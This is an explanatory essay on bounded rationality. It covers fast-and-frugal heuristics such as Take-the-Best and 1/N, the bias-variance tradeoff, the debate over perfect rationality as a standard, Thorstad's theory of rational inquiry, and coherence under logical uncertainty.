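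The same policy gives the wrong answer for Hamburg and Munich. They match on the first five cues, so the policy decides by number plates and picks Munich, which was the smaller city, with 1.23 million inhabitants.

### Tallying and 1/N

Someone who uses tallying counts the cues in favour of each city and chooses the city with more. Hamburg and Cologne have five each, so she must guess. Munich has six to Hamburg's five, so she makes the same mistake as before. Tallying uses every cue and ignores differences in their validity, unlike Take-the-Best, which uses the order of validity but bases each decision on one cue.

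The statistician's usual alternative is multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases and allows for overlap between cues. If most cities with a university also lie on the Intercity railway, for example, regression avoids counting what is largely the same evidence twice.

Investors have an even simpler rule, known as 1/N. Someone with €10,000 and five funds puts €2,000 in each. Finance textbooks recommend choosing the portfolio with the best balance between expected return and variance. For 25 assets, this requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how far each pair of assets moves together. An investor who follows 1/N needs none of these 350 numbers.

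### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain less-is-more effects with a standard result from statistics:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

A method that learns from a sample of data would give a different answer with a different sample. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of its answers across samples. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictable part of what the method has to predict, and no method can remove it.

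Suppose a woman has one day's reading from which to estimate a town's average midday temperature in May. Single days scatter around that average with a variance of 9. If she uses the reading as her estimate, her bias is 0 and her variance is 9, so her expected squared error is 9. She could instead start from the national average and move only a third of the way towards her reading. Her estimate would then have a third of the scatter and so a ninth of the variance, which is 1. If the town is 3 degrees warmer than the national average, she will be 2 degrees too low on average. Her expected squared error is then 2² + 1 = 5, so the more rigid method has the smaller error. If she wanted to predict the temperature on another day, noise would add 9 to both errors, and the more rigid method's would still be smaller.

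With nine readings from unrelated days, the variances fall to 1 and 0.11, but the rigid method still has a bias of 2. The flexible method is now more accurate, with an error of 1 against 4.11. The two methods tie at two readings. The rigid method also depends on the town being fairly typical. If the town were 6 degrees warmer than the country, the bias would be 4 and the error 17, even with only one reading.

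A flexible method can also mistake accidents for patterns, which statisticians call overfitting. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, fitted curves to the daily temperatures in New York in 2004 and used them to predict those in 2005. A flexible curve, a polynomial of degree 25, missed the 2004 temperatures by 2.4 °C on average, while a much smoother one of degree 4 missed them by 2.8 °C. But the degree-4 curve predicted the 2005 temperatures better than any of the others, simpler or more complex.

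The sum of squared bias and variance applies directly to temperatures but not to the city task, where an answer is either right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance are no longer additive when answers are scored this way. For example, someone who overestimates how much larger Hamburg is than Cologne still chooses Hamburg, so her bias causes no error.

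Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore tested the explanation on Take-the-Best itself, in two artificial environments where they knew the true pattern. They compared it with a version that requires more computation because it recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues have left undecided. That version fits known cases better. Yet Take-the-Best predicted better in the environment where cues overlapped, and worse in the one where they were unrelated, although it had no bias there. In both environments, variance accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two methods. Bias is therefore not an advantage in itself, though a method may have to accept some bias to reduce variance.

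### Simple rules against regression

In their 1996 contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who knew different numbers of cities and different amounts about each. Every simulated person judged all 3,403 pairs of cities. On average across these levels of knowledge, Take-the-Best was right 65.8 per cent of the time, regression 65.7 per cent and tallying 65.6 per cent. Users of Take-the-Best looked up about six of a possible 20 pieces of information per pair. Two rules that also counted evidence *against* a city were right only about 62 per cent of the time, because they sometimes favoured a city the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein prevented that, the gap disappeared.

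Recognition also produced a less-is-more effect. In a pilot study of 26 students in Chicago, the German cities they recognised were larger than the ones they did not in about 80 per cent of comparisons. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else can use recognition on about half the pairs and must guess on the rest, so she scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent. Someone who recognises every city and knows nothing else must guess every time and scores 50 per cent. It is debatable, though, whether the second person has more useful information, because after learning the remaining names she can no longer tell which cities are famous enough that she would have heard of them anyway.

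In the 1996 contest, regression's weights were fitted to the populations of all 83 cities, so the contest could not test how well regression would predict new cases. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a contest that tested prediction. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. The contest used 20 problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates, with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues each. Each method was fitted to a random half of the objects and then tested on pairs from the other half.

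| Method | Correct on new pairs | Cues looked up per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-Best | 71% | 2.4 |
| Tallying | 69% | 7.7 |
| Regression | 68% | 7.7 |

Regression did better than both simple rules on the half of the data used to fit it, so it had overfitted. Ten of the 20 problems came from a textbook on regression, so the organisers probably did not pick them to suit heuristics. But the form of the data may have favoured the simple rules. In a problem about homelessness in American cities, for example, the researchers reduced five of the six cues to "above the median" or "below the median", which removed detail that regression can use.

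In a separate test on the same 20 problems, Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey compared Take-the-Best with a stronger method than regression, a Bayesian network that took days of computing to estimate which cues depended on each other. Take-the-Best came within three percentage points of the network's accuracy but did not match it. Together, the tests show that using one reason can work better than a particular way of combining many, and nearly as well as another that takes much more computing.

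Recognition alone has predicted results well outside the laboratory. Before the 2003 Wimbledon men's tournament, researchers ranked the players by how many people in a sample had heard of them, and predicted that the better-known player would win each match. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, rankings based on which names amateur players recognised were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the official seedings, a difference of about four matches out of 127. Two years later, amateurs' recognition scored 68 per cent and the seedings 70. In the 2004 European football championship, laypeople's recognition did worse than the average expert. The rule works where the press writes about winners and people read it, and there it predicts about as well as expert rankings.

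### Dividing money equally

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N, which splits money equally among N assets, with 14 portfolio-choice models on seven sets of financial data. They judged the models on returns not used to estimate them. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on return relative to risk, the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. DeMiguel and his co-authors concluded that estimation errors more than cancelled the gains from optimising.

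Those errors can be large. If an asset returns 0.8 per cent a month on average with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, ten years of data estimate the average with a standard error of 5/√120, or about 0.46 percentage points. The investor can hardly tell a good asset from one that returns nothing on average, and a program that looks for the best portfolio will put most money into assets whose past returns were high by chance. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated that an investor would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before the optimising models beat 1/N for a portfolio of 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50 assets.

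Gigerenzer has used the larger figure, five hundred years, in writing for the general public. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes him and warns that the research behind the story is messier. The investment site Hedge Fund Alpha reports that DeMiguel and his co-authors tested the rules using portfolios of stocks as the assets, instead of single stocks, and acknowledged that this favours 1/N. Each portfolio already spreads its risk, so an investor loses less by ignoring the differences between them. Li adds that results from a few datasets may depend on which ones the researchers selected. The study is strong evidence that optimising on poor estimates can be useless, but weaker evidence for 1/N as a general policy, since following it can do harm if one of the N options is a fraud.

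### Which rule suits which environment

Suppose the best possible weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1. The first cue outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third. Adding up the weights will then always give the same answer as Take-the-Best, which stops at the first cue that separates the options. Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that no linear rule, meaning one that adds up weighted cues, can be more accurate than Take-the-Best when each weight is greater than the sum of those after it. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, however, the two lesser cues can together outweigh the first, and Take-the-Best will sometimes give the wrong answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues found the first pattern in only 4 of the 20 problems. That pattern also guarantees only that Take-the-Best will match the best weights, so when Take-the-Best is more accurate than regression, the reason must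 be that those weights are hard to estimate.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer list the conditions that favour each rule. Take-the-Best does relatively well where cues differ widely in validity and overlap a good deal, and where information is scarce. Tallying does relatively well where cues are about equally valid and overlap little. The 1/N rule suits an investor who has many options, little data and a market that is hard to predict.

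People seem able to learn some of this from feedback. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants played bank consultants who used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. They judged 24 pairs without feedback, and were then told the right answer after each further pair. Take-the-Best gave that answer about 90 per cent of the time in one group, and a rule that added up weighted cues did so in the other. Choices that agreed with Take-the-Best became more common in the first group and less common in the second. Many everyday decisions, however, provide feedback that is much less clear and less frequent.

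### The work of ordering the cues

A person cannot follow Take-the-Best until she knows which cues are most valid. To work this out exactly for the German cities, she would have to check nine cues on 3,403 pairs, which is more than 30,000 comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the rule seems to take little work partly because its defenders do not count these comparisons.

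One reply is that a rough order is good enough. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Martignon and Hoffrage found the order that gave the most correct answers on half of the cities, then tried it on the other half, where it did worse than ordering the cues by simple validity. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also tested a rule they call Minimalist, whose user looks up cues in random order and decides by the first one that separates the cities. On average, its accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points below that of the best rules, although the gap grew to about 4 points for someone who knew everything about every city.

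A Minimalist user still has to know which way each cue points, but general knowledge often supplies that. Few people need data to guess that homelessness is higher where unemployment is high. Tests on 63 real data sets have also shown that a handful of examples is enough to make substantial progress in learning simple rules, and that tallying does best when there are very few examples. The objection therefore counts against the claim that Take-the-Best is undemanding for a beginner, but it has less force against the idea that a beginner can do well with some simple rule.

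### Machine-learning rivals

In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared Take-the-Best with a neural network, two methods that judge a new case by its resemblance to stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. When the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, Take-the-Best matched or beat all the others. When they learned from more, the complex methods did better. Chater and his colleagues concluded that Take-the-Best performed well but not noticeably better than the others, and that its accuracy was no strong reason to think people use it.

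Brighton replied in 2006 that they had tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from. Such a test favours methods that memorise their examples, increasingly so as the examples make up a larger share of the cities. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, Take-the-Best beat every rival at every sample size. He found similar results on most of 20 data sets. His correction is sound, because the point of learning is to predict new cases. But the rival methods all date from the early 1990s or before, so we cannot infer from his result how Take-the-Best compares with the best current methods.

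Brighton's result also leaves open whether people use Take-the-Best, since a rule's accuracy doesn't show that people use it. The rule saves time only if the mind looks up cues one after another. If the brain retrieves many cues at once, as Chater and his co-authors suggested it might, stopping early saves little time.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love offered a different explanation of the contests in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018). A Bayesian starts with a prior, a set of credences held before seeing the data, and the stronger the prior, the less the data can change her credences. They proved that tallying and Take-the-Best are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors about how cues relate to the answer. As the prior weakens, the Bayesian model turns into ordinary regression. In all their simulations,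 models between the two extremes predicted best.

The temperature example has the same structure. The national average is the woman's prior estimate, and she has to choose how far to move from it towards the average of her readings. Suppose towns typically differ from the national average by 3 degrees, as hers does. The best policy is then to move half the way after one reading, two thirds after two, and nine tenths after nine. The table gives the expected squared error of four policies.

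| Readings | Keep the national average | Move a third of the way | Move the best distance | Use only the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.11 | 0.9 | 1 |

The woman who moves the best distance always gains from more readings, as Good's theorem about free information would lead us to expect. This suggests a different interpretation of less-is-more effects. Extra information hurts someone who gives it too much weight, and ignoring it is one way to avoid that mistake, but giving it the right weight is better. Parpart, Jones and Love concluded that heuristics do well because their implicit priors resemble the environment, not because they are simple.

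A defender of heuristics can accept the mathematics but reply that Parpart, Jones and Love deliberately set aside limits on computation, which are the reason for studying bounded agents. To find the best prior, an agent has to know how towns differ from the country, or how cues overlap, and learning this takes data and work. With one reading, the best policy improves on the fixed rule of moving a third of the way by only 0.5. Someone who misjudged the reliability of her reading and moved nine tenths of the way would have an error of about 7.4, worse than under the fixed rule. So the Bayesian analysis undermines the claim that ignoring information is best in itself, but a heuristic may still be the best rule that a particular agent can manage.

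### Does the theorist still optimise?

Gigerenzer's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development presents its programme as an alternative to the dominant "optimization paradigm" in cognitive science, economics and behavioural biology. It is an alternative in its account of how the agent decides. The person who chose Hamburg did not maximise anything, and unlike the car buyer in Stigler's theory, she did not calculate when to stop searching.

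Chater and his co-authors reply with a version of Friedman's "as if" argument. Aerodynamic calculations help to explain the shape of a bird's wing, even though birds don't perform them. In the same way, probability theory can explain why a simple rule succeeds in its environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves rely on an explanation of this kind when they use the bias-variance equation.

The theorist who runs a contest also prefers the rule with the most correct answers, which is maximising over a short list. This is much like bounded optimality, except that Gigerenzer and his colleagues compare only rules that someone has written down. They can therefore make the modest, testable claim that one rule beats another under stated conditions, without claiming that either is the best possible.

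Choosing from even a short list of rules requires a standard of success. Czerlinski and her co-authors averaged over 20 problems, which gave each problem equal weight and treated every mistake as equally bad. In an emergency ward, sending home one patient with a heart attack is far worse than admitting several without, so a rule that is right more often may be the worse one to use. The theorist has to calculate expected utility to show this, even if the doctor who uses the rule never does.

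Gigerenzer's side can answer that the theorist often lacks those probabilities too. Markets change, and nobody knows how next year's returns will differ from last year's, so there may be no optimum for her to compute. She can still find out which rules have held up across many different conditions. But she has to assume that the next environment will resemble some of those in which she tested the rules, and people who use a rule have to recognise which environment they are in.

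## Does perfect rationality remain the standard for limited agents?

Calling a judgement irrational requires a standard, and the traditional one is perfect rationality. Some philosophers keep this standard for limited agents and accept that all such agents fall short of it. Others lower the standard to what these agents can achieve. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) leaves open what makes a belief rational and argues that limited agents mainly need norms for inquiry, the work of gathering and assessing evidence.

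### The standard picture and the Linda problem

In 1996 the philosopher Edward Stein gave the name "standard picture" to the view that people ought to reason by principles based on logic, probability theory and similar systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "based on" is unclear. Stein uses logic to explain why someone who believes that birds sing and bees waggle should believe each half of that claim, but he uses probability for the reverse step, from two separate beliefs to their combination. The choice matters because someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten unrelated claims should be only about 35 per cent sure that all ten are true, even though the claims together logically imply the combination. A defender of the picture therefore has to say which system governs which beliefs.

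The best-known evidence that people depart from the standard picture is the Linda problem. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked participants whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people had judged how closely Linda resembled a feminist bank teller, not how probable it was that she was one.

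In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler instead asked how many of 100 people who fitted the description were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. Most participants made the error with the original wording, but fewer than a third did with the new one.

Gigerenzer takes results like this as evidence that people reason well about probability when they meet it in a familiar form. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible", and a reader who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" may assume that the first means a teller who is not a feminist. On this account, many participants gave a sensible answer to a different question. Kahneman and Tversky had found a similar drop with a question about a health survey. They inferred that counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. Since that could explain the drop, the drop doesn't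 show that the original answers were correct.

The drop fits both explanations, because the new wording changes the question's meaning and makes it easier. Another result favours Kahneman and Tversky's explanation. When they offered participants a $10 bet on either statement, 56 per cent bet on the feminist bank teller, although a bet on "bank teller" would win whenever that one did. The bet did not mention probability, but some participants may still have taken "bank teller" to exclude feminists.

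Both sides accept the rule that a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts. Gigerenzer relies on it when he counts the answers about 100 people as correct. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well people reason rather than about the standard itself. Limited computing power doesn't excuse the error either, because the rule takes only a moment to apply. Requirements that nobody can meet, such as logical omniscience, are a more serious problem for the standard picture.

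### Grading agents who cannot reach the ideal

In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), the philosopher David Christensen argued that an ideal of rationality can be correct even if no human can reach it. His defence depends on distinguishing two uses of "ought". People use the directive "ought" to tell someone what to do, as in "you ought to see a dentist". They use the evaluative "ought" to describe how things would ideally be, as in "a clock ought to keep perfect time". Perfect time is the right standard for judging clocks even though no clock keeps it.

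Engineers grade heat engines against a limit of this kind. An engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, and no real engine gets that far. But an engine that reaches 40 per cent is better than one that reaches 30, and engineers can use the limit to see how much room for improvement remains. In the same way, we could grade people against perfect rationality without requiring them to reach it.

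People often judge beliefs without asking whether the believer could have done better. A man with a delusion may be unable to stop thinking that his neighbours are plotting against him, but people don't call his belief rational for that reason. In 2015, the philosopher Declan Smithies applied similar reasoning to logical omniscience. He distinguished ideal rationality, which requires logical omniscience, from ordinary standards, which make allowances for human limits. Someone who is unsure of a difficult theorem may be reasonable by ordinary standards and still fall short of the ideal.

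The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this strategy with introductory physics, which ignores friction but still shows how force, mass and acceleration are related. A theory of rationality might likewise start with ideal agents and then ask how closely people approximate them. By that measure, an adult who checks more of her beliefs for consistency than a young child does would count as more rational. The comparison is a good reason to start with the ideal. But physicists later add friction and regard the fuller model as an improvement, so the comparison doesn't justify treating the ideal as the finished theory, as many philosophers do.

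### When coming closer to the ideal makes things worse

Grading people by how close they come to perfect rationality is harder than grading engines, because perfect rationality has many requirements. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make the outcome worse. Economists call this the problem of the second best.

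An agent that can't meet every requirement of perfect rationality can do worse by meeting one more of them. Suppose a man has to estimate how long it takes to get to the airport. The drive takes 60 minutes, and hold-ups add 20 on average. A perfectly rational traveller would estimate the driving time correctly and allow for every kind of hold-up. The man can't think of everything that might delay him, so he allows for no hold-ups, but he also mistakenly believes that the drive takes 75 minutes. His two errors nearly cancel out, and he arrives five minutes late on average. If he learns the correct driving time but still ignores hold-ups, he will arrive 20 minutes late on average.

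A defender of perfect rationality can reply that the ideal explains why the correction backfired. Because missing a flight is costly, expected utility theory ranks the man's old habit above his new one. He could also add a margin of 20 minutes without listing the hold-ups. This reply is sound, but a defender who makes it must give up the idea that a person becomes more rational with every requirement she meets. Anyone who grades limited agents by their distance from the ideal has to say how to measure that distance, which is why the philosopher Julia Staffel's case for approximating the ideal relies on measures of incoherence.

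### Requiring only what an agent can do

The second answer starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can". Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, thinks nobody can have a duty to carry out reasoning that is beyond them, just as nobody can have a duty to lift a five-ton boulder by hand. Even a long calculation that someone can carry out may be irrational if she has better uses for her time, just as walking from Oxford to London may be irrational for someone who could take the train.

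Those who side with Christensen can accept all this for the directive "ought" and still use the ideal for grading. Bounded and ideal rationality would then be two compatible kinds of assessment. Thorstad leaves room for this view but leans towards a stronger one, that the only kind of rationality is one that takes cognitive limits into account. He argues that we shouldn't recognise a second kind of rational thought that ignores the limits of our minds, since we don't recognise a second kind of rational action that ignores the limits of our muscles. A defender of the ideal can answer that beliefs differ from actions, because how well the evidence supports a belief doesn't depend on the believer's strength or speed.

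Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) proposed a standard that limited agents can meet. An agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would serve its goals, and it must remove some of the inconsistencies in its beliefs. Some inference is required because an agent that drew no conclusions would hardly have beliefs at all. If a man says that it is raining but sees no connection between rain and wet streets, umbrellas or staying dry, it is doubtful that he believes it. The requirement also depends on which inferences are feasible for the agent, so a person who misses a remote consequence of her beliefs can still be minimally rational.

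Cherniak's requirement that an agent make some inferences from its beliefs works well as a condition for having beliefs, but it is too weak as a guide to good reasoning. Smith, who held a lit match over a petrol tank, meets this requirement because he makes plenty of other inferences, yet he plainly should have inferred that the match could ignite the petrol. We also need to specify which inferences an agent should make.

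Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), argued that making more inferences can be a fault. Anyone who believes that it is Tuesday can infer that it is Tuesday or the moon is made of cheese. With ten further statements to choose from, she can form 1,023 such "or" sentences, and with thirty, more than a billion. All of them follow from her belief, but almost none is worth having. Harman concluded that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivialities. Thorstad, summarising part of his book in the Brains Blog post *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, lists Harman's three reasons: trivial beliefs waste effort, fill limited storage and make it harder to retrieve anything useful.

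Mental clutter is another case of the second best. An ideal agent believes every consequence of its beliefs and can recall any of them at once. A person without such recall may do worse by storing more consequences, because useful facts, such as how much petrol is in the tank, become harder to bring to mind. A defender of the ideal can reply that an agent need only be ready to accept a consequence when it comes up. That avoids storing trivialities, but no human is ready to accept every difficult theorem on sight.

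### Which limits should count?

Anyone who relaxes the standard of rationality for some cognitive limits has to say which ones. In 2022 the philosopher Jennifer Carr contrasted limits that seem to lower the standard, such as slow processing and small memory, with others that don't, such as unreliable heuristics and overconfidence in one's driving. She argued that any line theorists of bounded rationality draw between the two kinds is arbitrary. A standard that ignores cognitive limits avoids this problem.

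Thorstad proposes to hold fixed only an agent's cognitive architecture, the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. The architecture includes the size of a person's working memory but not its current contents. Slow processing therefore lowers the standard an agent must meet, but using a bad heuristic doesn't, because the same mind could have used a better one. Forgetting a partner's birthday isn't an architectural fact either. Thorstad admits that the boundary isn't perfectly sharp, but points out that philosophers accept the distinction between culpable and blameless ignorance even though they disagree about where to draw it.

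This proposal classifies most of Carr's examples well but handles permanent damage less well. Suppose a brain injury leaves a man unable to stop believing that his wife is an impostor. If the injury has changed his architecture, no standard consistent with "ought implies can" can require him to believe otherwise. Yet his belief still seems irrational. One can say that he is doing as well as he can and that his belief is still bad, but this means judging the believer and the belief separately.

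The philosopher Robert Pasnau keeps an ideal but builds human limits into it. He first asks what would count as perfection for beings like us in a world like ours, then how much of it we can reasonably expect in everyday life. Thorstad prefers a standard that applies directly to what an agent does, such as a requirement to use the most reliable method available to her. We can use such a standard to judge a hurried person without first describing the best state any human could reach.

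### Thorstad's theory of rational inquiry

Thorstad's book builds on five claims. Cognitive limits affect what it is rational for a person to think. Theories of rationality should focus at least as much on the process of thinking as on the beliefs that result. Heuristics are often rational. Whether a particular heuristic is rational depends on the environment. Many apparent failures of reason come from people reasoning as well as their limits allow. These claims draw on Simon, Gigerenzer and resource-rational analysis, but they don't specify which inquiry an agent should carry out. Thorstad proposes the reason-responsive consequentialist view to fill that gap.

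Suppose a pharmacist can't quite read the dose on a prescription. She can trust her best guess, which her evidence gives a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, or ring the doctor, which settles the matter but keeps other customers waiting at a cost of 3. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)* sets out three main commitments, which apply to her as follows:

- *Consequences.* An inquiry is right if it is the best one available, meaning that it promotes the most value. If a wrong dose of a heart drug would do 1,000 units of harm, ringing prevents an expected harm of 20 at a cost of 3, so she should ring. If a wrong dose of a skin cream would do only 50 units of harm, ringing prevents an expected harm of 1, so she should trust her guess.
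- *Evidence.* Rightness depends on what the agent's evidence supports. If she rings about the heart drug and finds that her guess was correct, ringing was still right.
- *Response to reasons.* An inquiry is rational only if the agent carries it out for the reasons that make it right. A pharmacist who rings because she enjoys chatting to the doctor does the right thing but doesn't act rationally.

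Under Good's type II rationality, the advice to a pharmacist who cares about her patients would be similar. On Thorstad's view, the harm to patients counts even if she doesn't care about it. Knowledge and understanding can also have value in themselves, so an inquiry can be worthwhile without any practical use. Thorstad assesses inquiries separately from the beliefs they produce, so a verdict on an inquiry implies nothing about whether the resulting belief is rational.

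The appeal to evidence raises a difficulty because thinking can benefit only an agent with logical uncertainty. The theory therefore needs probabilities that allow for this uncertainty and an explanation of where they come from.

### His three arguments

Thorstad first argues that any theory of rational inquiry must, at a minimum, explain how to trade one use of time against another and why people should think harder when more is at stake. It must also condemn many stereotypes without condemning useful rules of thumb. For example, a man may be reasoning well when he concludes that a tree in his home town is a pine, but not when he concludes that a woman in a boardroom is a secretary. The Brains Blog attributes the difference to the harm that the second conclusion could cause. Critics may reply that this explanation is incomplete, since the man may also be ignoring good evidence that the woman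 is a director.

He next argues that his theory explains norms that other theories struggle with. On this theory, cluttering the mind with trivial beliefs is a fault because they use up effort and memory without bringing any benefit. The theory also explains why Smith should have connected the match with the petrol, which would have taken a moment and might have saved his life. Tracing the remote consequences of his other beliefs would have gained him little. A chess player can likewise weigh effort against benefit when deciding how far ahead to look. Similarly, if someone accuses a friend of theft, loyalty may require a person to look harder for evidence of innocence, but it needn't require her to believe more than the evidence supports.

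These explanations depend on the values assigned to effort, knowledge and loyalty. A theorist who adjusts them after deciding which norms are correct can justify almost any norm, much as a psychologist who chooses the penalties freely can make any behaviour look optimal. The argument is strongest where the benefits are obvious, as they were for Smith.

Thorstad's last argument is that people can count as rational on the theory when they count as irrational on the standard picture. He gives anchoring and the Wason selection task as examples. In the usual version of that task, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 could reveal a violation, but most people choose the A alone or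 the A and the 4.

Choosing the 4 makes more sense if people treat the task as gathering evidence about a general pattern. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 10 ate at a certain restaurant and 20 are ill. One hypothesis is that everyone who ate there fell ill, and the other is that the restaurant had nothing to do with it. A randomly chosen ill person has a 50 per cent chance of having eaten there on the first hypothesis and a 1 per cent chance on the second, so asking her is very informative. A healthy person has no chance of having eaten there on the first hypothesis and a 1 per cent chance on the second, so asking her will probably reveal almost nothing. The ill person corresponds to the 4 and the healthy person to the 7.

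This shows that the usual choice can come from a good method of inquiry, but not that it answers the experimenter's question well. The rule in the task concerns only the four cards, so someone who ignores the 7 could miss the one card that breaks it.

### Is the theory too demanding?

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an exchange between Thorstad and three other philosophers, Alexandra Peláez, Z Quanbeck and Jeremy Shipley. Quanbeck argues that Thorstad's theory undermines its own defence of ordinary thinkers. If a rational inquiry must promote the most value, people who read celebrity gossip should usually be finding out how to do more good instead. Someone may use anchoring efficiently to answer a question she had no good reason to ask. Quanbeck recommends recognising several kinds of rationality, so that such an inquiry could be rational as a way of reaching accurate beliefs even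 if it was a poor use of time.

Thorstad separates two complaints in this objection. The first is that the best option is hard to identify, which is a problem for every theory that tells people to choose the best. He replies that people can often find good options, and that rationality might come in degrees. The second is that the theory demands too much sacrifice. Thorstad suggests that consequentialists can accept the demands, soften the theory or argue that it demands less than critics suppose. He thinks extra kinds of rationality would only add to the demands. For example, a separate norm of learning as much as possible might require everyone to live like the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth.

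Allowing degrees of rationality is reasonable, but it weakens the third argument. Thorstad had claimed that many anchoring biases result from *fully* rational processes. If the processes are only fairly good, then people are fairly rational, and a defender of the standard picture could say the same about someone whose credences are nearly coherent.

Peláez objects that the theory leaves out standards internal to inquiry. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but a person can still do it well or badly, depending on how she chooses sources and weighs contrary evidence. Thorstad answers that an inquiry can be good *as an inquiry* without being rational. Similarly, a burglar can pick a lock skilfully even though he shouldn't be breaking in. This reply protects the theory, but Thorstad thereby accepts that people may want to evaluate inquiries in a way the theory doesn't cover.

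### Rational inquiry and irrational beliefs

A well-run inquiry can still end in a belief that violates the standard picture. Suppose a woman planning a dinner believes that none of her guests eats fish. She also believes that Paul is a guest and that he ordered salmon last month. These beliefs are inconsistent, but she hasn't put them together. To rule out every such inconsistency, she would have to go through everything she knows about her guests before each dinner, which would rarely be worth the effort.

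Her belief that no guest eats fish could still be rational by Simon's definition of procedural rationality. Thorstad instead assesses inquiries and beliefs separately, so he can grant that the belief is irrational and still say that she inquired rationally. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* adds that people could have avoided many irrational beliefs only by inquiring irrationally, which a rational person won't do. Mentioning only the faulty belief when assessing her would therefore be misleading.

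The reply is consistent, but it concedes much to the standard view. In his doctoral dissertation, *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2020), which preceded the book, Thorstad suggested that when people violate traditional norms, it is often better to blame the theory than the person. In the later post, he blames theorists for focusing on beliefs and neglecting how people reach them, but he doesn't claim that the traditional norms for belief are false. Someone can therefore accept his whole theory of inquiry and still judge beliefs by the standard of perfect rationality.

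Shipley wants to keep the norms for belief distinct in this way, and he compares belief with blame. Blaming an innocent man might calm a mob, but that wouldn't make the blame fitting. Likewise, the benefits of a belief are no evidence that it is true. He adds that practical considerations can still affect how much evidence is enough. A pharmacist might need more evidence to justify believing she has read the dose correctly for a heart drug than for a skin cream. Thorstad replies that his theory is compatible with both this view and its rivals, so the theory doesn't settle whether a limited agent's beliefs have to be coherent.

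## Must a limited agent's beliefs be coherent?

Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi shows how much coherence demands. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit. Suppose it is a 7. The statement that it is a 7 is then a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a coherent agent must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the agent must give the statement a credence of 0. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would naturally say 10 per cent, which coherence rules out in either case.

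A laptop can find that digit in a moment, but finding one further along may cost more than the bet's potential winnings, and some are too far along for any computer to find.

### Certainty only for what the agent has worked out

The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem in 1967 in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, which replaces logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. A woman who hasn't computed the digit can't rule out any of the ten candidates, so she may give each 10 per cent. Her ten credences should still add up to 100 per cent, because she knows that exactly one candidate is right. Once she has done the computation, she must give the digit she found a credence of 100 per cent. Hacking also allowed that someone may know one thing, know that it implies another, and still not know the other, as happened to Smith with his match and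 the petrol.

As early as 1950, Good proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that can change through thinking alone. A chess player might give White a 70 per cent chance of winning, then raise it to 95 per cent after studying the position for ten minutes, although no piece has moved.

Both answers permit the sensible credence of 10 per cent, but they offer little guidance on what to believe before the proof is found. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result, that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed bound. Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to become more confident in the conjecture when they heard of Zhang's result, and they ask how much more confident they should have been. A rule that fixes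 only the credences of claims already proved or refuted doesn't settle that question.

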